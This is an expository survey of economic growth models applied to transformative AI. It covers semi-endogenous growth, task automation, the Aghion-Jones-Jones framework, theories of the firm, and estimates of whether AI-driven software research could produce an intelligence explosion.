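# Economic models of transformative AI: growth, firms and the limits of current theory

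## Growth models, tasks and firms: the concepts needed

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most or all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. Nobody has yet observed an economy that runs on it, so economists reason about it with models. They mostly use existing theories of long-run growth, models of production that split work into tasks, and theories of why firms exist, all developed for a world in which people do the work.

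### Transformative AI and the growth record

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 by its consequences, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by the ability to do any intellectual task a person can. A system could in principle meet that test without affecting measured growth for years. One of the thresholds they list for transformative AI is output growth of at least 30 percent a year, which would double an economy in under three years. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, prefer to define it within a growth model, where AI is transformative once machines replace labour closely enough that accumulating machines drives growth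 on its own.

The historical record is very different. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which compounds to nearly a twentyfold rise. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during that period without visibly changing the growth rate. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives this as one reason to expect little change in total growth for a decade or two.

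The longer history of growth weakens the inference. Industrial economies have normally had steady growth and a steady labour share (the fraction of national income paid for work, about 60 percent in the United States), but Trammell and Korinek note that world growth clearly sped up when the Industrial Revolution began. Growth could speed up again. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek 2024) describes simulations in which AI becomes able to do all work within 5 to 20 years, output grows more than tenfold in 20 years, or about 12 percent a year, and wages collapse.

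### Why capital alone cannot sustain growth

Robert Solow's growth model of 1956 is the usual starting point. In a common version, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings), labour L and a productivity term A:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Economists call A total factor productivity (TFP), because its growth is the part of output growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. The exponent on capital, α, is about one third. With A and L fixed at 1, eight times the capital therefore yields only twice the output. Capital has diminishing returns because the same number of workers must operate all the machines, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

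Now suppose households save 24 percent of output, which pays for new machines, while 6 percent of existing machines wear out each year. Capital accumulates until saving just covers the wear, when 0.24 × K^(1/3) = 0.06 × K. Growth stops at K = 8, where output is 2. If households double their saving rate to 48 percent, output climbs to about 2.8 and stops again. Saving more therefore raises output to a higher level, but growth continues indefinitely only if A keeps rising. Solow's model takes the path of A as given.

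### Why ideas differ from goods

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained A within the theory by considering what kind of good it is. Most goods, such as machines, are rival, meaning that one person's use rules out another's. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it at once.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, twice the inputs would yield three times the storage. Economists call this increasing returns, and it arises entirely because both factories can use the same design.

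Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, because people can share the same idea. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program.

### The idea production function

Where new ideas come from is the job of one equation, the idea production function:

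dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the flow of new ideas. R is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers add to the flow. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow when λ = 1, but less than doubles it when λ is below 1, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows.

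Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = θ R^λ A^(−β). For g to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). If research effort grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at rate λn, and A^β grows at rate βg. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

g = λn / β

If research effort stays constant, n is zero and growth fades away. In Romer's original model β is zero, so a fixed research force can sustain constant growth and a larger one brings faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that industrial countries' record contradicts this, and proposed the version with β above zero. This version is called semi-endogenous growth theory because research produces growth, but the long-run rate ultimately depends on population growth, which is determined outside the model.

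Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is zero. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the research effort behind it and called the ratio research productivity, which should hold steady if β is zero. In their best-known case, the computer chip, the number of transistors doubled about every two years from 1971, or 35 percent a year. To measure effort, they added up research spending at some forty semiconductor firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. By 2014 effort had risen 18-fold while the growth rate stayed at 35 percent, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every decade. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give total falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

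Bloom and colleagues found that research effort across the whole US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Defenders of the older models could reply that a bigger economy makes more products, so the research effort per product, and the yield of that effort, may not have changed. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single product lines, and found that research productivity fell there too. It fell by about 5 percent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

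If λ is 1, Jones puts β at about 3 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for chips. Maintaining the same growth rate then requires 2^3 = 8 times as much research effort after each doubling of economy-wide productivity, but only 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as much after each doubling of chip density. Trammell and Korinek observe that data of this kind identify only the ratio λ/β. The data therefore fit either a world in which ideas get much harder to find or one in which both parameters are close to zero because research must proceed in sequence. In the second case, a million additional researchers, human or artificial, would achieve little.

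On the first reading, λ/β is one third, so research effort that grows by 4.3 percent a year, the US average since the 1930s, supports idea growth of 1.4 percent. But research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, and if the number of researchers grew by 1 percent a year, idea growth would fall to a third of a percent. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can rise without limit. In the semi-endogenous model, growth therefore slows without AI, so 2 percent a year is a generous baseline.

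AI matters in this theory because it could make research effort less dependent on population. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the size of the world's present research workforce. That computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. If research effort doubled at the same pace and λ/β remained one third, ideas would double every thirty months in the steady state, or grow about 32 percent a year. The calculation assumes that research needs only computing power and that the chip stock can keep doubling. Trammell and Korinek expect the supply of people to build chips to slow such a boom eventually.

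### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Task models can show which work machines take over, unlike models with only one kind of capital and one kind of labour. They treat output as the result of many tasks, of which machines do a share m and people do the rest. The effect of automation depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ. When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, users raise the quantity used of the first task relative to the second by σ percent.

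Two tasks are enough to see why. Let x be the amount of calculation in an economy and z the amount of deciding what to calculate, and let output be

Y = [½ x^ρ + ½ z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Computers raise x while z stays at 1. With σ = 2 the formula becomes (½√x + ½)², so a hundredfold rise in calculation gives 5.5² = 30.25. With σ = 0.5 it becomes 2/(1/x + 1), and the same rise gives 2/1.01, or 1.98.

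| Calculation (x) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30.3 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

When σ is above 1, plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output cannot exceed 2 even with infinite calculation. Deciding is then a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Jones uses the same contrast to explain why a desktop computer with 100 million times the transistors available in the 1970s has not made its owner 100 million times more productive.

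Spending also shifts between the tasks. Each task starts with half of all income. After the hundredfold rise, calculation earns 91 percent if σ is 2, but only 1 percent if σ is 0.5, because its price has fallen faster than its use has grown. This second pattern underlies Baumol's cost disease. When σ is below 1, the work that machines do best shrinks as a share of the economy, and income shifts to whoever performs the scarce task. As long as people perform it, automation raises their wages.

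### Faster growth and explosive growth

Diminishing returns in Solow's model come from a shortage of workers. If machines can do every task, m equals 1 and the shortage disappears, because new machines also supply labour. Suppose a machine produces output worth half its cost each year. With the saving and wear rates used above, the stock of machines grows by 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.06 = 6 percent a year, indefinitely, even without new ideas. This is exponential growth, faster than before but at a constant rate. If better technology then lets a machine produce output worth its full cost each year, the growth rate rises to 18 percent, and it keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving.

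Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising. The idea production function yields an extreme form of explosive growth when machines do the research and their number rises in line with A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate of ideas θ A^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate still falls toward zero. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a singularity. The table shows output relative to year 0 under explosive growth that starts at 2 percent, with λ − β = 1.

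| Year | 2% a year | 10% a year | Explosive growth | Growth rate in the explosive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.6 | 107 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 117 | infinite | infinite |

No real economy could produce infinite output, because land, energy or some other limit would bind first. But the table shows how late the acceleration could become visible. The explosive economy trails the one growing at 10 percent until the last six months, and for two decades it is hard to distinguish from business as usual. Trammell and Korinek conclude that steady growth in the statistics cannot rule out a sudden acceleration driven by automated research. Because it isn't evidence for one either, much of the argument depends on estimates of λ, β and σ.

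### Why firms exist

Growth models describe how much an economy produces, but not who organises the work. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist, with managers directing people and resources by instruction, if prices can coordinate an economy with nobody in charge. His answer, as he retold it in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), was that using markets is costly. Buyers must discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they receive and settle disputes, all of which economists now call transaction costs. A firm saves on these costs by replacing many bargains with administrative decisions. But administration is also costly and imperfect, so a firm survives only where it coordinates more cheaply than the market or another firm would. (The later property-rights theory focuses instead on who owns the assets.) On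 Coase's account, AI would tend to shrink firms if it reduced the cost of contracting more than the cost of management, and to enlarge them if it did the reverse.

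## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating production and the search for ideas

Much of the economic debate about transformative AI uses a framework from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones that became a chapter in a conference volume in 2019. They built the framework largely from older ideas. Charles Jones, one of the three, had proposed semi-endogenous growth theory. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with spinning machines and steam engines, and ask why growth and the labour share stayed so steady through two centuries of it, and what might change that.

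### Zeira's model of automation

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) supposed that output comes from many tasks, each done by people until somebody invents a machine for it. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues use, σ equals 1 and the tasks combine into Solow's formula, Y = A K^α L^(1−α). The exponent α is now the combined weight of the tasks that machines do, so automation raises it.

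Suppose A grows at rate g and the workforce is constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth g_Y equals g plus α × g_Y, which gives

g_Y = g / (1 − α)

With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work, 2 percent when they do half and 3 percent when they do two thirds. Better technology raises output, and households invest part of the gain in more machines. The more tasks machines can do, the more this investment adds to output.

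Zeira wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Producers buy a machine only where wages are high enough to make it worth the price, so new machines widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The model has a serious flaw as an account of long-run growth. Capital's share of income equals α, so growth and the capital share should both have risen as automation spread, but neither did for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, acknowledge that labour's share goes to zero in the 1998 model. They fix this by adding new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ below 1.

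### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it can barely rise. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and audiences would object to a performance that used less. But musicians' wages must roughly keep pace with factory wages, or nobody would play. The cost of a concert relative to a manufactured good therefore rises without limit.

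The outcome depends on the buyers. If they can do without the expensive service, it shrinks into a luxury, as stately houses and hand-made pottery did. If they insist on the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, workers have to move into the slow sector. Suppose half the workforce starts in each sector and productivity in the fast one rises by 2 percent a year. Baumol's formula then gives total output growth of 1 percent a year at first, falling to 0.24 percent after a century, when 88 percent of workers are in the slow sector.

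Baumol thought the nature of an activity determined whether its productivity grew quickly or slowly, whereas in the model of Aghion and colleagues, the slow tasks are the ones nobody has automated yet.

### Steady growth with continuing automation

With a share m of tasks automated, and capital and labour spread evenly over their tasks, output is

Y = A [m^(1/σ) K^ρ + (1 − m)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

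At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = A / [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L], and the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (m/(1 − m))² ÷ (K/L). Automation raises m, which shifts income to the owners of machines. But as machines accumulate, K/L rises and automated goods become cheaper, which shifts income back to labour, as in the earlier two-task example.

Automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks and spreads the same machines over more, so each task still done by people gets more labour and each automated task gets less capital. When σ is below 1, automation therefore acts like an improvement in labour combined with a slight dilution of capital. This matters because growth theory has long held that steady growth needs technical change that works, on balance, by making labour more productive.

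Aghion and colleagues found that growth can settle down if a constant fraction h of the tasks still left to people becomes automated each year. With A and the workforce constant, the long-run growth rate is

g_Y = h / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year yields 2 percent growth. The table shows this case with the 24 percent saving rate and 6 percent wear rate used above for Solow's model. These rates keep capital at about three years' output.

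| Year | Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 69 | 50% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 230 | 90% | 73 | 53 | 73% |
| 461 | 99% | 6,700 | 4,500 | 67% |

The paper's simulation shows the same pattern. Over 500 years, growth approaches 2 percent and the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent, yet the capital share levels off at about a third. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of income, because the work they do is essential and scarce. If automation is too fast relative to saving, however, the capital share goes to 100 percent. In the example, this happens when h exceeds 9 percent a year.

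The result also requires automation to be the only kind of progress, but machines also improve after they are introduced, as tractors did after replacing horses. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2 percent a year as well, and time automation to keep the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth keeps speeding up because each year's accumulation of machines applies to a larger part of the economy. A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, while A grows by 0.4 percent a year. It produces spells of slow growth with a high capital share, rather like the United States in the years before the paper.

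In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of signed public reviews from 2023, Philip Trammell finds this last exercise ad hoc but thinks the basic model belongs in most introductions to growth theory. In that model, the economy behaves as if labour were getting steadily more productive, even though the improvement is in machines rather than workers' bodies.

The evidence for the mechanism is thin. Capital shares have risen in many American industries since about 2000, which is consistent with faster automation. Yet Aghion and colleagues found little correlation across industries between the adoption of robots from 2004 to 2014 and the change in the capital share. Carmakers bought more than half of all new industrial robots in 2014, so most other industries may have had too few for a useful comparison. Seth Benzell, the other Unjournal reviewer, doubts that the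 capital share rose at all and suspects that the measured rise reflects monopoly profits. A stable labour share does not determine the value of σ either, since Nakamura and Zeira also obtain one with σ above 1 by assuming that each further task needs a more expensive machine.

### Automating research

The same task structure can describe research, with machines sequencing genomes or solving equations while people do the rest. Aghion and colleagues set λ to 1 and let goods production use only people and ideas, Y = AL. If σ is below 1 and β is above zero, a single burst of research automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because researchers remain the scarce input. If σ equals 1, the burst raises the growth rate permanently. If σ is above 1, machines can fully replace researchers, and under fairly general conditions growth explodes without any further automation.

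Continuing automation has a stronger effect. When a fraction h of the remaining research tasks becomes automated each year and the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of ideas is

g = [h/(1 − σ) + n] / β

This is the semi-endogenous formula with one new term. Concentrating researchers on ever fewer tasks has the same effect as adding researchers, so growth no longer requires a growing population. With β = 0.5 and n = 1 percent, ideas grow by 2 percent a year without automation. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, at σ = 0.5, raises that to 6 percent.

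The formula holds only if capital accumulates fast enough to equip all the automated tasks, which it does when β is below 1. If β is about 3, the economy-wide estimate, machines become the bottleneck, and the same automation raises idea growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

### Four routes to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, and Trammell and Korinek later adopted their labels. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. A Type II explosion ends in a singularity, where output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper gives four examples. In the table, α is the automated share of production, m is the automated share of research, R is the number of human researchers, and η measures how strongly ideas raise output.

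| What machines do | Equations | Condition | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production | Y = AK | A keeps growing | Type I |
| All research | Y = AL; dA/dt = K A^(1−β) | β < 1 | Type II |
| Part of both, with σ = 1 | Y = A^η K^α L^(1−α); dA/dt = K^m R^λ A^(1−β) | η/(1−α) × m/β > 1 | Type II |
| All the work of improving AI | dC/dt = C^(1+ω); dP/dt = C^κ F(K, L) | ω > 0 and κ > 0 | Type II |

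When machines do all production, output grows at g + sA − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ the wear rate. In this all-machine economy, described earlier, growth speeds up as technology (A) improves. If σ is below 1, leaving even one task to people would prevent this acceleration.

When all research is automated, more ideas raise output, some of that output becomes research machines, and the machines find more ideas. Whether this loop leads to a singularity depends on β. In a simplified version where capital moves in line with A, the singularity arrives after 1/[(1 − β) × initial growth rate] years. Starting from 2 percent growth, that is 63 years if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, and 250 years if β is 0.8. If β is 3, it never arrives, because ideas get harder to find faster than machines accumulate.

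A singularity without full automation is possible if σ equals 1, since machines can then partly make up for scarce people. If α, m and β are all one half, for example, it occurs when η exceeds one half. The condition also shows how the two kinds of automation reinforce each other. Take η = 1 and β = 3. Automating research completely is not enough until machines do more than two thirds of production as well. But as α approaches 1 the left side grows without limit, whatever the value of β. Trammell points out that full automation of both production and research therefore always ends in a Type II explosion, however hard ideas become to find. This could have been the paper's headline, Trammell writes, yet the authors never quite state it. (Trammell also found an error in the proof for partial automation, which the authors corrected. The result stands.)

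The remaining route goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

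Aghion and colleagues write C for productivity at cognitive tasks and P for productivity at physical ones. If ω is positive, as Good's argument assumes, each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, and C becomes infinite at a finite date. If the difficulty of finding improvements to AI rises quickly enough, ω is negative and the same loop slows down. Even infinite intelligence does little for output directly, because physical work still has to be done. Output explodes only if intelligence also speeds up the discovery of better physical technology, an effect κ measures. In this example, people could go on doing physical work with ever better tools.

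### Limits on automation, search and physics

Aghion, Jones and Jones were doubtful about these explosions, although their equations allow them. Some essential tasks may be impossible to automate, and if σ is below 1, one such task is enough to rule out the two routes that require full automation.

Research may also run out of easy discoveries. It is hard today partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier. An AI that can absorb the whole literature might escape that burden. But if good ideas are themselves getting scarcer, Aghion and colleagues note, AI may provide better researchers without solving that problem.

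Physical limits could constrain growth even in a fully automated economy. Computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power stations improved modestly, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. If every task is essential, growth depends more on the power stations than on the computers.

Such a limit rules out infinite output but can still allow a very large rise. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a superintelligence makes 90 percent of tasks free while the rest do not improve. Output rises tenfold if workers and machines stay in their current tasks, and a hundredfold if they all move to the remaining ones.

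### Firms, competition and the incentive to innovate

The model so far leaves out firms' incentives to innovate. In practice, firms pay for research because a new product earns monopoly profits until a better one replaces it, and AI could shorten that period. An appendix to the 2017 paper describes innovation in two stages, in which machines deliver a new general technology and human researchers then turn it into a product. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the machine stage becomes instantaneous, the return to human research falls to zero and growth stops.

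That conclusion does not follow from the appendix's equations. When the machine stage takes no time, they reduce to the ordinary model of competing innovators, in which a firm keeps its profits until rivals finish the human stage. In that model, firms do some research whenever it is profitable. The equations do support the weaker conclusion that a faster machine stage makes each innovation less valuable and so discourages some human research. Aghion and colleagues note that growth can explode again if machines do both stages.

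AI could also make it easy to take a rival's product apart and copy it. A moderate threat of copying pushes leading firms to innovate to stay ahead, but if copying is nearly immediate, firms have no reason to innovate first. They might then rely on secrecy and stop filing patents, which disclose how an invention works. Platforms that control data could also keep competitors out and charge high fees to the businesses that depend on them.

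Aghion and colleagues expect AI to make employees easier to monitor and their mistakes easier to reverse, so managers can delegate more and organisations become flatter. They also expect firms to outsource more low-skilled work but pay a premium to the low-skilled workers they keep. British data show a partial parallel, in that low-skilled workers gain more than high-skilled workers from being in a research-intensive firm. Aghion and colleagues do not derive these predictions from their growth model, and Benzell thinks AI could just as plausibly increase centralisation.

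### Simplifications that later models dropped

The biggest simplification is that the model takes automation as given. The fraction h does not depend on wages, the price of machines or how good AI has become. Aghion and colleagues said they did not know enough to do better. Nakamura and Zeira let producers compare the cost of a machine with the wage before they automate a task. Other models make automation a product of research. Trammell observes that growth can then become explosive for some parameter values, whereas the paper's fixed pace of research automation gives only steady growth.

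Most of the paper also assumes that all tasks have the same productivity. Jones and Tonetti later let tasks improve at different rates so they could measure how much the slow ones hold back growth. Restrepo studied economies in which machines can do everything, as did Trammell and Korinek.

Households in the paper also save a constant fraction of income, whoever receives it. Benzell and co-authors dropped this assumption in a model where young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they saved. Automation moves income from wages to the owners of capital, who are mostly old, so saving falls. In some cases it falls so far that later generations are poorer than they would have been without automation.

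## AI that improves AI software: when does progress accelerate?

In the models of Aghion and colleagues, research machines are a form of capital, so adding more of them requires saving and investment. A narrower feedback loop can run on existing chips. AI systems find better algorithms, training data and code, and the improved systems then do more research, which improves them again. If this loop keeps speeding up without extra chips or people, researchers call it a software-driven intelligence explosion. An explosion could start soonest in software because a laboratory can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

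AI already does some of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But this feedback does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

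### The condition for acceleration

Let A now stand for software quality and C for the computing power that runs AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so research effort is R = C × A. The idea production function then becomes

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, the condition is the one given earlier for automated research: growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

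Most papers state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort quadruples the AI workforce, which completes the next doubling of effort in half the time. If r is one half, the workforce grows by only 41 percent and the next doubling takes longer. As a historical parallel, they cite world population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people also meant more ideas for feeding people.

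Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which makes the software almost 370 times better. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

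| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Growth rate relative to the start | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2 months |
| 6 | 15.2 | 5.1 | 27 days |
| 9 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 12 days |

At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

The continuous equation also has an exact explosion date, 1/((λ−β)g), where g is the initial growth rate. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to growth of 15.4 percent a month, which puts the date at 16.6 months. That is earlier than the last row of the table because growth in the equation speeds up from the first day rather than after the first doubling.

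These dates are less certain than the condition for acceleration. How fast growth accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, but data on past research mostly identify the ratio λ/β, which determines only whether it accelerates. A λ of 1.40 would also mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, whereas most of this literature assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio is unchanged, β is 0.72 and the difference falls to 0.28. A tenfold speed-up then takes 12 doublings, and the explosion date moves from 16.6 to 23 months.

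### Why the length of a research cycle matters

The equation treats feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve their successors in steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that software therefore cannot improve infinitely by a finite date unless the steps become ever shorter. If every step takes at least a week, only a limited number fit before any given date, and each adds a finite gain. Software could still improve faster than any exponential.

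For infinitely many cycles to finish by a finite date, the length of a cycle has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, take two years in total. If they instead last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the cycles still shrink towards zero.

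A frontier training run can now take three months or more. In the example above, every doubling from the third onward takes less time than that. Progress can therefore follow the calculation only if AI can be improved without a new training run, for example by repeatedly refining an existing model, or if training gets much faster. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but do not know how far either can go. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum that no software can reduce, and treats the explosion date as a sign of where the mathematical model must break down. Progress could still accelerate a great deal before then.

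### Estimates of the returns to software research

To estimate r, researchers pick a type of software, measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and compare that with the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by counting the people who had published in a field. Their central estimates of r are 1.9 for language models (90 percent interval 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1). Chan and colleagues took their values of λ and β from this work, averaging over three fields of AI.

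Estimates for older kinds of software vary more widely. Davidson and colleagues cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. All three are well above the one third that Jones's figures imply for the whole economy, but below the 5 that his figures imply for computer chips.

Eth and Davidson (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, 2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought, 2025) simulate the process with a central r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the odds that software alone can sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other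 human obstacles. They rate the odds higher for feedback loops that include chips. The 50 percent estimate is reasonable because the range for r extends well above and below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The most serious problem with the data is that compute grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the measured software progress may depend on bigger computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations they studied account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale supply a factor of 2,700, and the rest supply a factor of only 2.6. If software research on fixed hardware could produce only gains that don't depend on scale, r would be far below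 1.

That reading may be too pessimistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that laboratories had a strong incentive to look for methods that suit large computers, because their computers kept getting larger. Researchers with fixed hardware would look for different methods, as many academic laboratories do now, but no historical series can show how much they would find.

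Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to run the model. And the equations have been tested only on economies and industries that grew by a few percent a year.

### Compute for experiments

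So far we have used C only to run the AI researchers. They also need compute to test their ideas, and if hardware is fixed, a thousand times more researchers must share the same compute for experiments. Whether that stops the acceleration depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn from small ones, but someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale.

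Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research labour and experimental compute using the formula that task models use to combine tasks. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, and γ is the weight on compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
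| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition, a negative β, is very hard to meet. It would mean that ideas get easier to find, so a constant team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI. The middle condition is also hard to meet, because compute makes up about two thirds of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's figures. With γ at two thirds, λ/β would have to exceed 3 instead of 1.

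Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the compute and staffing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If a 1 percent fall in its relative price leads laboratories to use more than 1 percent more compute per employee, σ is above 1. From 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for scarce compute.

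Their second specification counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not replace large experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms do not help either, because they reduce the cost of an experiment and the cost of the frontier model by the same proportion.

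There is good reason to doubt both results. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should leave the first estimate unchanged, but the estimate clearly changes. The second estimate depends on much weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, although it is one of the two inputs they want to compare. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were stable, but the result could be overturned if it changed over the decade.

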